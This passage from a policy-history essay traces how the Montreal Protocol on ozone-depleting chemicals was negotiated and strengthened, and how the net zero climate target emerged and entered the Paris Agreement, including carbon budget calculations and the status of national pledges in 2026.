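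In both cases, people who could do the work quickly and whom the senators already trusted were in place beforehand. The proposals were still being developed, whereas the standard account of policy windows has them prepared before the opportunity arises. Iklé's lock was an engineering concept that the laboratories turned into hardware over the next three years. Carter's group did its study while the crisis was unfolding, and Nunn's interest sped it up.

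The originators of the two ideas also differed in their power to carry them out. Carter and Perry went on to work in the department that was spending the money, where they had the authority to push a slow program along. Iklé ran an agency that could argue about missiles but had no control over their launch panels.

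## The ozone layer

Unlike the warhead locks and the Nunn–Lugar law, protecting the ozone layer required an agreement among dozens of governments. Some of their countries were home to the companies that made the harmful chemicals, and nobody had observed any damage when the talks began. The treaty came thirteen years after the first scientific warning, and its first limits were too weak to solve the problem. Governments then tightened them so fast that industrial countries had to stop almost all production of the main chemicals within nine years of the treaty.

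### How chlorine destroys ozone

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule instead of two. About 90% of it is in the stratosphere, which begins roughly 10 kilometers up, according to IGSD's *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path* (2025). Stratospheric ozone absorbs ultraviolet radiation that would otherwise reach the ground and damage DNA.

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, seemed to be ideal industrial chemicals because they were not flammable, corrosive or toxic. From the 1930s onward, companies used them in refrigerators, spray cans, insulating foam and solvents for cleaning circuit boards. In his 2005 Senate testimony, *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, Richard Benedick, the former chief American negotiator, said that scientists discovered the danger by chance. In 1973 Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone of the University of Michigan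 were studying rocket emissions when they worked out that free chlorine in the stratosphere could destroy ozone for decades, though there seemed to be very little chlorine there. A year later Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland of the University of California, Irvine, identified CFCs as a source. Nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks CFCs down, so they drift upward for years until strong ultraviolet light splits them and releases their chlorine.

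A free chlorine atom takes one oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, leaving ordinary oxygen and chlorine monoxide (Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂). When the chlorine monoxide meets a lone oxygen atom, the two oxygen atoms pair up and release the chlorine (ClO + O → Cl + O₂), which can then destroy another ozone molecule. A single chlorine atom can destroy roughly 100,000 ozone molecules before another reaction removes it. Small emissions can therefore do a lot of harm, and because some CFCs last for more than a century, the harm continues long after the emissions stop. If a government waited for proof before acting, decades of further ozone loss would already be unavoidable.

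### The spray-can ban and ten years of deadlock

The 1974 paper started a fight with the chemical industry. Rowland and Molina testified to legislators and argued in the press for a ban. In 1977 Congress gave the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) power to regulate any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated to affect the stratosphere", so the agency did not have to prove harm first. That year the government also moved to ban CFCs from most spray cans. The ban caused little disruption. Grundmann (2018) points out in *Ozone and climate governance* that many consumers had already switched to alternatives, and that companies could use existing technology to sell them roll-on deodorants, pump sprays and cans that used butane. Canada and Sweden passed similar bans.

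The remaining uses of CFCs, such as refrigeration and electronics, were harder to replace. *The Technology Assessment Approach to Climate Change* (2002), by Edward Parson, a policy scholar who has written a history of the ozone negotiations, describes two 1979 estimates of how far the United States could cut its CFC use. RAND estimated 25% at most, at any price, and a committee of the National Academy of Sciences estimated 50%. Both relied on industry surveys and interviews, and both ended up supporting the industry's position that cuts would be difficult, costly and dangerous. People who wanted larger cuts could not rebut this, because the engineers who knew what was possible worked for the companies.

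The international talks were also slow. *Protecting the Ozone Layer*, a United Nations history (Andersen and Sarma, 2002), dates the UN Environment Programme's first plan of action to 1977, its negotiating group to 1981 and the first specific proposal to control CFCs to 1983. The talks then split into two camps. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted everyone to ban CFC sprays, and the European Community wanted everyone to cap production capacity. Each camp proposed what it had already done at home, so its own plan would have required it to change little.

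The Vienna Convention of March 1985 committed its members to cooperate on research but did not limit any chemical. Its most useful result was a separate resolution, which the United States and its allies introduced at the last moment. *Ozone Diplomacy* (2019), a summary that draws on Benedick's book of the same name, explains that the resolution authorized the UN agency to reopen negotiations, with the aim of reaching a binding protocol in 1987. Before the talks, the agency would hold a workshop on the costs and effects of possible controls. European industry opposed the resolution and many governments were unenthusiastic, but it passed because Denmark, West Germany and the Netherlands broke with the rest of the European Community and because Mostafa Tolba, the UN agency's head, pressed for it.

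### The timing of the ozone hole

Two months later, in May 1985, Joseph Farman and two British colleagues reported in *Nature* that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station was about 40% lower than in the 1960s. They had hesitated to publish because the numbers seemed unbelievable. Benedick said American and Japanese satellite data had not revealed the drop because the software automatically rejected readings so far below what the models predicted.

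Scientists reported the ozone hole two months after governments signed the Vienna Convention, so it cannot explain why they agreed to negotiate the Montreal Protocol or why they set a deadline of 1987. But the hole was public knowledge throughout the protocol negotiations, which opened in December 1986, and an account by New Zealand's atmospheric research institute counts it among the critical reasons for the treaty's wide acceptance (NIWA, 2025). People often tell the story as if the hole produced the treaty, while GESDA's *We Solved the Ozone Hole Problem 40 Years Ago* mistakenly puts the discovery two months after the signing of the Montreal Protocol.

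The ozone hole was also unexplained. The accepted models did not predict it, and Benedick recalled that most scientists treated it as an anomaly that might have a natural cause. Thirty years of measurements showed no statistically meaningful loss over the middle latitudes, where most people live. At existing emissions, the models predicted no global loss for at least twenty years. The few measurements of ultraviolet radiation at ground level showed that it was falling. Susan Solomon and her colleagues had proposed in 1986 that reactions on the surfaces of polar clouds were releasing the chlorine, but the expedition that could test the idea was still flying over Antarctica while diplomats settled the final text in Montreal. Its first results came out about two weeks after the signing.

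The ozone hole probably added urgency to the negotiations without supplying an argument. This case fits well with Birkland's finding that a focusing event works best when organized groups are already in place. The Vienna resolution had given the negotiators a mandate and a date before anyone outside a small British group knew about the hole.

In September 1986 the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a coalition of about 500 American producers and users, accepted the need for international controls. The European Community still resisted them. Benedick's delegation once came across an official Community instruction drafted on the letterhead of Atochem, a French CFC producer. In the spring of 1987, opponents inside the Reagan administration tried to reverse the American position and remove Benedick, arguing among other things that people could protect themselves with hats and sunglasses. The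 resulting ridicule helped persuade Reagan to confirm the American position personally. On September 16, 1987, twenty-four countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol.

### The parts of the treaty

*Modest first cuts.* The protocol covered five CFCs and three halons, which are bromine compounds used in fire extinguishers. Industrial countries had to freeze their CFC use at the 1986 level from 1989, then cut it by 20% from mid-1993 and by 50% from mid-1998. The Americans had wanted to go nearly to zero, and the Europeans had wanted little more than a freeze. Negotiators weighted each chemical by how much ozone it destroys, so a country could choose which CFCs to cut as long as the weighted total came down. The cuts were modest in their effect on the atmosphere, but they were hard on some American manufacturers. Companies there had already given up the easy uses, so halving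 what was left threatened makers of refrigerators and electronics.

*Scheduled reviews.* The treaty required governments to reassess its limits in 1990 and at least every four years after that, using the latest evidence. They could tighten the limit on a chemical already listed by a two-thirds vote that bound every member without further ratification, but adding a new chemical required ratification. People who praise the treaty for starting small and strengthening are referring to these provisions, which made a weak first step acceptable by setting a date and a procedure for replacing it.

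*Separate expert panels.* In late 1988 the treaty's members set up four panels, one each on atmospheric science, the effects of ozone loss, technology, and economics. In 1990 they merged the last two into the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel. Researchers on the science panel reviewed the literature. The technology panel worked very differently, and Parson regards it as the treaty's real innovation.

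The organizers of the Montreal Protocol's technology assessment panel decided that private companies held most of the knowledge they needed. They set up a working group for each use of ozone-depleting chemicals, such as solvents, foams and refrigeration, and filled the groups mostly with engineers from companies that bought CFCs. They excluded CFC manufacturers until 1990 because negotiators distrusted them after years of obstruction. Each group estimated how far and how fast companies could cut their use of the chemicals. The groups often reported that cuts could go further than people had believed, and these estimates usually proved right or slightly cautious.

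Companies had never had much reason to help regulators restrict them. Parson argues that they sent good people this time because the 50% cut was already coming and they needed replacements. The panel let them work on the problem with their competitors while protected from antitrust law. The organizers dealt with bias by choosing members who understood the same technology well enough to challenge weak claims but had different financial interests. A firm selling one substitute faced firms selling others and users who would bear the cost if the switch came too soon.

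*Limits on trade with non-members.* If a few countries had stayed out, CFC factories could have moved there, and cuts elsewhere would have achieved little. Members therefore had to stop importing the controlled chemicals from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect. Later they also had to stop exporting the chemicals to non-members and buying products from them that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. A country that stayed out would lose its suppliers and export markets among members.

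*A fund for poorer countries.* Developing countries that used little of the chemicals per person got an extra ten years to meet each limit, but many wanted money as well. Early in the talks an Indian diplomat had told Benedick, "Rich man's problem – rich man's solution." In London in 1990 governments created the Multilateral Fund, which pays the extra cost of switching away from the chemicals, and two years later they made it permanent. China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992. Both had held out for financial help, so the fund probably influenced them more than the threat of trade limits, though the two influences are hard to separate.

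### From 50% to zero

In March 1988, six months after the signing, the Ozone Trends Panel, an international group of scientists that NASA had organized, reported that ozone had thinned over North America, Europe, the Soviet Union, China and Japan between 1969 and 1986. The models behind the treaty had underestimated the loss. Scientists also calculated that stabilizing chlorine at its current level of about three parts per billion would make the Antarctic loss permanent. Reversing that loss would require lowering chlorine to about two parts per billion, the level of the early 1970s, and a 50% cut in CFCs would not achieve this. DuPont, the largest producer, announced that it would stop making CFCs, and governments used the review procedure to tighten the limits repeatedly.

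| Meeting | CFC limits for industrial countries | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Freeze in 1989; 20% cut from mid-1993; 50% from mid-1998 | Halons frozen from 1992 |
| London, 1990 | 50% cut by 1995; 85% by 1997; phase-out by 2000 | Phase-outs for halons and two industrial solvents; Multilateral Fund created |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | 75% cut by 1994; phase-out by 1996 | Halon phase-out moved up to 1994; first limits on HCFCs, a milder substitute for CFCs, and on methyl bromide, a pesticide |
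| Montreal, 1997 | No change | Methyl bromide phase-out by 2005; licenses for imports and exports |
| Montreal, 2007 | No change | HCFC phase-out moved up ten years, to 2020 for industrial countries and 2030 for developing ones |
| Kigali, 2016 | No change | HFCs, which replaced CFCs and HCFCs, cut by 85% by 2036 in most industrial countries and by 80% to 85% by the mid-2040s in developing ones |

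The list of controlled chemicals grew from 8 to more than 90. The leading chemical companies had at first opposed a binding treaty, but they came to support it and then competed to sell substitutes, as Falkner (2005) describes.

The Kigali Amendment extended the treaty to hydrofluorocarbons, or HFCs, which contain no chlorine and do not harm ozone. Many of them, however, warm the climate hundreds or thousands of times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide. HFCs had spread because the treaty phased out the chemicals they replaced. Micronesia and Mauritius proposed controlling them in 2009, and agreement took seven more years, according to The Indian Express' *The Kigali Amendment at 10* (2026). To regulate these gases, members used a treaty that already had working panels and a fund, though its negotiators in 1987 had not set out to regulate greenhouse gases.

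### Four explanations of the success

Benedick emphasizes diplomacy under uncertainty. He credits governments with accepting real short-term costs to prevent a harm that was still theoretical, and says they did so because scientists worked closely with negotiators and the negotiators did not exaggerate. This explains the order of events better than accounts that rely on proof, since the proof came after the signing. It also explains the Vienna resolution, which happened only because particular people pushed for it.

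Benedick's account explains less well why the British and French, who knew the same science as the Americans, wanted the opposite. He himself attributes their resistance to the interests of a few companies. He was also assessing a negotiation he had led, although he is candid about how uncertain the evidence was and how close the talks came to failing.

Parson gives more credit to authoritative assessment. About 150 scientists from several countries had worked for more than a year on *Atmospheric Ozone 1985*, a review of nearly 1,100 pages, so the negotiators of 1986 and 1987 had a common body of evidence, even though it did not settle the question. After 1987, the technology panel provided the same kind of common evidence on feasibility. Comparing 1979 with 1989 makes Parson's argument fairly persuasive. Experts asked the same industries in both years how far they could cut CFCs, and the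 answer went from 25% to 50% at any price in 1979 to nearly everything within a few years in 1989.

Ten years of ordinary technical progress could account for some of the difference, and so could the alarming news of March 1988. But Parson also notes that the technology panel worked better in some cases than in others. When an industry thought it could block further controls, it sent weaker people, and the reports were poor and easy to challenge. When members expected a report to make or ruin particular companies, they stopped sharing information. This suggests that the prospect of regulation was a large part of why the panel succeeded, and that the panel's procedures turned that pressure into useful advice. The panel cannot explain the 1987 agreement, which was reached before the panel existed.

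Parson's lesson for climate policy was to set up similar industry groups for separate parts of the problem, such as steelmaking or household appliances, where firms already face regulation or expect it.

Other scholars credit the availability of substitutes and the small number of producers. Five companies in four countries dominated CFC production. In *Governing the Invisible Commons*, Epstein, Pérez and colleagues checked the case against a list of factors that help groups manage shared resources, and found that a few rich countries and firms could solve most of the problem on their own. But an industry with so few companies is also well placed to organize against regulation, as this one did until DuPont changed sides.

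The argument from substitutes depends on substitutes having led to regulation rather than the reverse, which Epstein and colleagues note is disputed. Substitutes clearly came first for spray cans, which is why the 1977 ban was easy. For other uses, regulation seems to have come first. DuPont scaled back its search for replacements around 1980, when regulation seemed unlikely, and revived it in 1986. Benedick acknowledges that the targets in the 1987 treaty were beyond the best technology then available. Four months after the signing, several hundred industry representatives attended a trade fair for substitutes in Washington, and AT&T soon announced a circuit-board cleaner made from citrus fruit. The treaty seems to have created much of the market for substitutes, which later made the treaty look easy.

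The sociologist Reiner Grundmann rejects the idea that science drove the policy, calling it the "linear model", in which knowledge flows naturally into action. Grundmann also disputes the official view that the treaty succeeded because scientists were united. On Grundmann's account, the spray-can ban put American producers at a disadvantage against European rivals who could still sell CFCs for sprays. The American producers complained, and a treaty was a way to put the same limits on everyone. This explains better than the other accounts why American companies changed their position in 1986, before the science was settled, while European companies kept citing scientific uncertainty.

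Grundmann is right that consensus came too late to explain the signing. He also argues that even the Ozone Trends Panel agreed that ozone was falling but not on why, but Benedick says the panel implicated CFCs beyond dispute. The panel's own conclusions were in between. It blamed man-made chlorine for most of the Antarctic loss and said that trace gases, chiefly CFCs, might have caused some or all of the smaller losses elsewhere.

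Commercial rivalry does not explain where the ban came from, because without the 1974 paper American companies would have had no disadvantage to complain about. Nor does it explain why governments moved from a 50% cut to a full phase-out in three years. A 50% cut that applied to every company would have satisfied one that only wanted equal treatment. New measurements showed that a 50% cut would not be enough, and the technology panel showed that a full phase-out was feasible.

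Grundmann also argues that ozone was a "tame" problem, with one clear solution and a way to tell when it had worked, while climate change is "wicked", because people disagree about what would count as solving it. Grundmann concludes that we should stop talking loosely about learning from Montreal. The problems do differ, since governments could ban CFCs and had only a handful of producers to deal with, whereas nearly all economic activity produces carbon dioxide. But the ozone problem looks tamer in hindsight than it did at the time. In 1979 the best available experts thought the solution was impossible, and the chlorine target came only after the signing. Grundmann also overlooks why the fund exists in remarking that developing countries "did not play a role".

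### The treaty in 2026

The treaty's members have phased out 99.5% of the ozone-depleting substances, according to its Ozone Secretariat. The science panel's 2022 assessment estimated that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic.

Individual years vary too much to confirm or refute that schedule. The 2025 Antarctic hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, and its peak ozone deficit of 36.7 million tons was over 25% below the 1990–2010 average, according to the UN's weather agency (WMO, 2026). The 2026 hole grew early and covered about 25 million square kilometers by mid-September, larger than average, according to Down To Earth's *Ozone hole reaches notable threshold early again as area increases above average* (2026). Cold air in the stratosphere helps form the polar clouds on which the reactions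 take place, so a cold winter can enlarge the hole even while chlorine is falling.

The HFC cuts under the Kigali Amendment are at an earlier stage. By November 2026, 176 of the treaty's 198 members had ratified the amendment, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda: Kigali Amendment Ratification Nears 90%*. Rwanda plans to cut its HFC use by 10% by 2029 and 80% by 2045. India is in a group with more time, and must freeze its use in 2028 and make its first 10% cut by 2032. Full compliance would avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100. Atmospheric measurements continue to show higher emissions of HFC-23, a very potent greenhouse gas and industrial by-product, than countries report. At their November meeting in Kigali, members asked the science panel for further analysis and encouraged countries to share their data voluntarily.

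The same meeting settled the fund's budget. The technology panel had estimated that developing countries would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion for 2027 to 2029, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda: Kigali Amendment Faces Crucial Test* (2026). Members agreed on $695 million, of which only $360 million is new money and $335 million is carried over from unspent funds. The previous three years' budget was a record $965 million. According to EIA's *An urgent need to reduce emissions*, the United States had repeatedly said a year earlier that the $965 million was too high and that the fund's committee was unlikely to approve spending much more than half of it. The unspent funds give that complaint some support. Still, governments have usually accepted the panel's judgment of what is technically feasible, and they gave much less weight to its judgment of what they should pay.

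The United States remains in the treaty and ratified the Kigali Amendment in 2022. It limits HFCs under the AIM Act, a 2020 law that reduces the total supply in steps. In May 2026, EPA loosened separate rules on which refrigerants new equipment may use. Supermarkets, for instance, now have until 2032 to install systems with low warming potential, and EPA expects the changes to save $976 million, mostly for supermarkets, according to Mondaq's *EPA Finalizes Changes To "Technology Transitions" Provisions Of The AIM Act* (2026).

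Gray (2026), in *EPA Faces New Lawsuits Over HFC Refrigerant Rule Rollback*, reported that several states and an environmental group sued. Three trade associations of distributors and contractors also sued. They welcomed the relief for home air conditioners but not the delay for commercial refrigeration. HARDI (2026), the distributors' association, argued that the delay raises demand for old refrigerants while the law keeps cutting their supply, and cited EPA's forecast that refrigerant prices would rise by 12% to 24% by 2029. HARDI also complained that EPA had ignored the industry's more than a decade of work to prepare for the change.

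## Climate change and the net zero target

The negotiators in Montreal argued over how fast to cut eight chemicals, but climate negotiators spent more than twenty years unable to agree on a goal. Most governments have since adopted the goal of *net zero*, a state in which people add no more carbon dioxide to the air than they remove and store. Some versions count every greenhouse gas. Scientists published the case for net zero in the late 2000s, governments put it into the Paris Agreement in 2015, and Sweden passed the first national net zero law two years later. The ozone treaty was signed thirteen years after the first scientific warning, while net zero entered a treaty about six years after scientists published the case for it. However, carbon dioxide emissions are higher today than in 2015.

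### The goals it replaced

At a 1992 summit in Rio de Janeiro, governments agreed to stabilize greenhouse gases at a concentration that would prevent dangerous interference with the climate, but they did not specify the concentration. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 instead set a percentage emissions cut for each industrial country. It took effect in 2005, but global emissions kept rising. Researchers then increasingly discussed a ceiling of 450 parts per million of carbon dioxide, which they thought would allow roughly 2°C of warming above the preindustrial level. The Copenhagen Accord of 2009 adopted the 2°C limit itself. *‘Dangerous trap’* (Harvey, 2021) describes these goals as a long series of attempts, each meant to improve on the one before.

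A safe concentration goal was hard to set because researchers didn't know precisely how much the world would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled. The accepted range was 1.5 to 4.5°C in 1979 and again in 2013, according to *Net Zero* (Allen, Friedlingstein and colleagues, 2022), a review of the idea's science and history. Warming rises with the logarithm of the concentration, so a 2°C limit means stopping at about 380 parts per million if the top of that range is right, and about 700 if the bottom is. The concentration passed 380 in the mid-2000s. A government could use the same science to justify an emergency program or doing very little.

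Percentage cuts were easy to measure but did not specify what should happen after the deadline. The 2°C limit described an outcome for the whole planet, so no single government could be held responsible for missing it. Oliver Geden, a German political scientist, called the limit "primarily symbolic" in 2013 and suggested climate neutrality as a more practical target. A year later, David Victor and Charles Kennel complained in *Nature* that the 2°C goal had let politicians "pretend that they are organizing for action".

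### A fixed amount of warming per tonne

For every trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide that people emit, the world warms by about 0.45°C. It makes little difference whether they emit it over thirty years or a hundred. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate research for governments, gives a range of 0.27 to 0.63°C. This relationship holds fairly well up to about 3°C of warming.

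This simple rule results from complicated processes that offset one another. Each extra tonne in the air traps a little less heat than the one before, but as the total grows, the oceans and forests absorb a smaller share of what people emit. Allen and colleagues think these effects may offset each other partly by accident.

In most models, the temperature stays roughly constant after carbon dioxide emissions reach zero, because two effects nearly cancel. The oceans and land keep absorbing carbon dioxide, which cools the planet, while the deep ocean gradually warms and draws less heat from the surface, which warms the surface. Both adjustments run at a few tenths of a percent a year or less. If people only held the concentration of carbon dioxide steady, the world would keep warming for centuries.

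Because warming depends on the total, every temperature limit implies a maximum amount of carbon dioxide, called a *carbon budget*. What remains of it is:

remaining budget = (limit − warming so far − warming expected from other causes) ÷ warming per tonne

*Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster et al., *Earth System Science Data*, 2026) estimates that human-caused warming reached 1.37°C in 2025 and will pass 1.5°C in about four years. It calculates the carbon budget from the average warming for 2016 to 2025, which is 1.24°C.

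- A limit of 1.5°C leaves 0.26°C of further warming.
- Forster and colleagues set aside 0.10°C for other gases and for the loss of the cooling haze that dirty fuels produce. That leaves 0.16°C for carbon dioxide.
- Dividing 0.16°C by 0.45°C per trillion tonnes gives about 360 billion tonnes, counted from the middle of the ten years.
- People have emitted about 213 billion tonnes since then, and feedbacks such as thawing permafrost take off another 7 billion.

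Calculated with unrounded inputs, the remaining carbon budget for an even chance of staying below 1.5°C is 130 billion tonnes of CO2 from the start of 2026. People emit about 42 billion tonnes a year, so the budget would last a little over three years.

Estimates of the remaining carbon budget are much less precise than they look. Global Carbon Budget's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) puts the budget at 150 billion tonnes. Repeating the calculation with the low and high ends of the IPCC's range for warming per tonne gives about 370 billion and about 35 billion tonnes.

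Holding the temperature at 1.5°C, 2°C or 3°C requires net emissions of about zero in each case, though a higher limit allows more time to get there. Each extra tenth of a degree allows about 220 billion more tonnes of CO2, or five years of emissions at the current rate. As long as people emit more than they remove, cumulative emissions and the temperature keep rising. Even if they cut emissions by 90% and then stopped cutting, the world would warm by another tenth of a degree every fifty years or so.

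The word "about" reflects uncertainty over the exact level of emissions that would halt warming. Allen and colleagues estimate that the temperature might hold steady with emissions of up to 3 billion tonnes a year, or might do so only if people removed that much, and nobody will be able to tell which for decades. They prefer to say that halting warming "as likely as not" requires at least net zero, and they think the IPCC's 2021 assessment went too far in calling it a definite requirement. The difference is small for policy, since 3 billion tonnes is about 7% of current annual emissions.

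Unlike carbon dioxide, methane stays in the air for only about a decade. A steady rate of methane emissions therefore produces a nearly steady amount of warming, and emissions need to fall only slowly for that warming to stop growing.

### Why it took until 2009

Scientists had most of the ideas behind the net zero target long before they combined them. In 1978 Siegenthaler and Oeschger observed that keeping the rise in carbon dioxide within 50% might mean burning not much more than 10% of the known fossil fuel reserves. In 2005 Shine and colleagues published figures that imply 0.47 to 0.49°C of warming per trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide over 20 and 100 years, almost exactly the modern value. They were comparing other gases with carbon dioxide and did not comment on this result.

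The 1992 convention defined its official goal as a concentration of greenhouse gases in the atmosphere. According to Allen and colleagues, this led one group of modelers to study how emissions change concentrations and another to study how concentrations change the temperature, while few people connected the two. The policy had shaped the research, and had probably delayed the finding that led to a new goal.

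Several research groups combined the earlier findings in 2008 and 2009. Myles Allen led one of them, so the review is partly a participant's account. The IPCC adopted the result in its 2013–14 assessment, concluding that total emissions of carbon dioxide largely determine how much the world warms, and that halting the warming means capping the total. The link between the research and the assessment is well documented, because the IPCC reviews published papers and the groups' papers were among those it reviewed.

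Between 2013 and 2015, scientists briefed government delegates in a series of UN meetings called the Structured Expert Dialogue. The report from those meetings mentions the importance of reaching net zero and gives indicative dates. Delegates to the Paris talks had therefore received the finding through an official channel. The claim that this finding led them to accept the goal is an inference.

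### Glen House

Meanwhile, a campaign for the same goal had started in Scotland. In early August 2013, about 30 lawyers, diplomats, financiers and activists met at Glen House, the country home of Tessa Tennant, a pioneer of green finance. Climate Home News' *Net zero* tells the story through some of the women who were there, including Christiana Figueres, who ran the UN climate body. Farhana Yamin, a lead organizer who had advised small island states through years of climate negotiations, had come to think the Copenhagen talks failed partly because they lacked a concrete, practical measure.

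Yamin knew that some experts wanted a limit on greenhouse gas concentrations and others wanted personal carbon budgets that would shrink and converge until rich and poor people had equal shares. Yamin chose zero because it was simple and applied to everyone, and took the idea from the Montreal Protocol's phase-out of CFCs.

Rachel Kyte, then the World Bank's climate envoy, was among those at Glen House most skeptical of the net zero target, and asked where the money and support for developing countries would come from. The group argued over whether a distant target would distract from action in the next few years, and whether the word "net" gave governments too much room to delay. Critics have raised both objections ever since.

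Kyte came to support the idea and took it back to Washington, and in 2014 the World Bank's president, Jim Kim, backed a net zero goal for Paris. Jennifer Morgan of the World Resources Institute, a think tank, had close ties to Angela Merkel's government. In June 2015 Merkel persuaded the other G7 leaders to call for the "decarbonisation of the global economy" over the course of the century, despite resistance from Japan and Canada. Yamin founded an organization, Track0, to gather support for the net zero goal.

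This account relies on the memories of people who took part, speaking about six years later and with some reason to credit themselves, though Kyte could date the meeting from the timestamp on a photograph. Their recollections are good evidence that the network brought the goal to the World Bank and the G7, but weaker evidence that Kim and Merkel would not have endorsed it without the network.

The link between the 2009 papers and the Glen House meeting is inferred from their dates. Climate Home News attributes Yamin's choice to the Montreal Protocol and does not mention the papers. The IPCC published the first volume of its assessment in September 2013, the month after the meeting. Several people at the meeting worked on climate professionally and had probably come across the argument, but nobody has documented where.

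Allen and colleagues credit the IPCC with brokering the move from science to policy, while the campaigners credit their own network. Both could be right. A target of zero could have looked like a slogan, but from late 2013 doubters could find the reason for it in a report that governments had approved. IPCC authors do not lobby, so someone else had to get the goal into the text.

### What Article 4.1 kept and left out

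A week before the end of the Paris summit, the draft still contained seven or eight options for turning the temperature limit into a goal that governments could be held accountable for. Laurence Tubiana, the French ambassador who steered this part of the talks, recalled hard discussions that lasted until the final Saturday morning. Many delegations did not want any numbers attached to the goals.

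Under the text they agreed, countries aim to stop the growth of emissions as soon as possible and then cut them rapidly. They aim to reach a "balance", on the basis of equity, between the greenhouse gases that people emit and the amount they remove from the air in the second half of the century.

The Paris Agreement does not contain the term "net zero", a carbon budget or a date for any particular country. The negotiators also asked for a balance between emissions and removals of all greenhouse gases, although stopping warming requires one only for carbon dioxide and the other long-lived gases.

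The missing carbon budget is the biggest departure from the science, and it probably made the agreement possible. A budget is a fixed quantity that has to be divided among countries, and those that had burned coal for two centuries would have had a weak claim to what was left. A target of zero is the same for every country, so nothing has to be divided. Khosla (2023) argues in *Can 'Net Zero' still be an instrument of climate justice?* that the idea succeeded largely because it is vague enough for governments with very different plans to sign up to it. Geden argued in 2018 that carbon budgets had influenced how people talk about climate policy but not what they decide.

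### From "the second half of this century" to 2050

Sweden was the first country to put a net zero target into law, with a date of 2045, and Britain followed with 2050. The University of Bath's *Writing Net Zero History* says it is unclear how the Paris Agreement's "second half of this century" became "by 2050".

The net zero target most likely came from an IPCC report that governments requested in Paris and received in October 2018. The report compared 1.5°C of warming with 2°C. It found that staying within 1.5°C, with little or no overshoot, required carbon dioxide emissions to fall 45% below their 2010 level by 2030 and reach net zero around 2050. The 2050 date depends on choosing the stricter limit, since the date for 2°C was about 2075.

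The report's influence varied by country. It had no part in Sweden's law, which came more than a year earlier. The link is documented in Britain, where, within days of the report, ministers asked the government's climate advisers to reconsider the national target, and changed the law the following June. France also passed a 2050 target into law in 2019.

Elsewhere, the evidence for the report's influence is mostly that countries set targets after it came out. Nineteen countries had set or planned a net zero target by September 2019, and more than 70 had one by November 2021. Harvey credits the report with most of this increase. But António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, was also pressing every government to commit to net zero by 2050, and leaders wanted something to announce at the Glasgow climate summit of 2021. Some of the Glen House network had been campaigning for net zero by 2050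 since before the Paris summit, so the date had supporters before the IPCC calculated it.

The largest developing countries chose later dates, 2060 for China and 2070 for India. India announced its target days after its environment secretary had said that net zero was not the solution and that the amount of carbon a country emits on the way there matters more.

### The targets and the emissions

Countries with net zero targets accounted for 92% of the world economy in early 2023. When the United States abandoned its federal target in 2025, the share fell from 93% to 77%, according to Net Zero Tracker's *Intent to integrity*. Including the 19 American states that kept their own targets raises it to 83%.

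The American withdrawal was by far the largest, and most other governments kept their net zero targets. Net Zero Tracker's *Net Zero Stocktake 2026* (2026) reports that 137 of 198 countries and territories have targets, covering at least 76% of global emissions. The share of these targets set in law or formal policy rose from 67% to 73% in a year, but the adoption of new targets has stalled.

Companies have retreated more quietly. More of the 50 largest listed companies have weakened or dropped emissions targets than have strengthened them, mostly since 2024, and banks and oil companies stand out. A company can weaken its targets while keeping its net zero date, for example by loosening an interim milestone or calling a commitment an aspiration.

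Carbon dioxide emissions are still rising, but more slowly. Total emissions grew by 0.3% a year over the past decade, compared with 1.7% a year in the decade before, and the Global Carbon Budget team expects them to reach 43.3 billion tonnes in 2026, up from 42.8 billion. Emissions from fossil fuels alone rose by 0.9% a year to a record in 2025. The team expects fossil fuel emissions to fall by 0.4% in 2026, the first fall since 2020, according to Gulf News' *Fossil fuel emissions see rare decline* (2026). This is partly because of the growth of solar power, wind power and electric cars, and partly because of the war in Iran, which closed the Strait of Hormuz and made oil expensive. One of the researchers expects a rebound when the oil tensions ease.

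The UN Environment Programme compares countries' pledges with the emissions cuts needed to meet climate goals. In its latest report, covered in Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026), its analysts conclude that the world can no longer avoid overshooting 1.5°C. The path with the least overshoot requires greenhouse gas emissions to fall 18% below the 2025 level by 2030 and 45% below it by 2035. If governments kept all their current pledges, emissions would fall by only 5% to 8% by 2030 and 11% to 15% by 2035.

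The gap between countries' pledges and their actual policies had also narrowed, mainly because the analysts had taken the American pledge out of the calculation. When a country drops a pledge it was not keeping, the gap shrinks but the country's emissions don't change.

Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) expresses the same gap in degrees of warming. Current policies lead to about 2.7°C of warming by 2100. Meeting every pledge for 2030 and 2035 would bring that down only to 2.6°C, but meeting every net zero target as well would bring it to 1.9°C. Most of the promised reduction in warming therefore depends on the more distant net zero targets. The group also singles out the United States, Canada and New Zealand for rolling back climate action.

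The effect of net zero targets is hard to find in these numbers. *5 years of fighting climate change haven't done much*, from Boston 25 News, reports the same group's estimate that projected warming fell by a full degree in the five years after Paris and has not improved in the five years since. Most national targets date from the end of the first five years or later. This timing makes it harder to credit the targets with the improvement, but it does not show that they had no effect. Laws take years to affect power stations and cars, and the projections might have worsened without the targets. Falling prices for solar panels and batteries could also explain much of the slowdown in emissions, and no study has cleanly separated their effect from that of the targets.

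### Does a distant target excuse delay?

In 2021 the climate scientists James Dyke, Robert Watson and Wolfgang Knorr called net zero a "dangerous trap". They argued that it encourages faith in future technology and so "diminishes the sense of urgency surrounding the need to curb emissions now".

The technology they had in mind removes carbon dioxide from the air. Computer models that calculate the cheapest route to a climate goal tend to include a great deal of it, because a method nobody has yet built at scale can look cheap in 2060. "The model will eat it up," Duncan McLaren of Lancaster University told Harvey. McLaren and Nils Markusson argue that promises of this kind have made climate goals look achievable since the 1990s while emissions kept rising.

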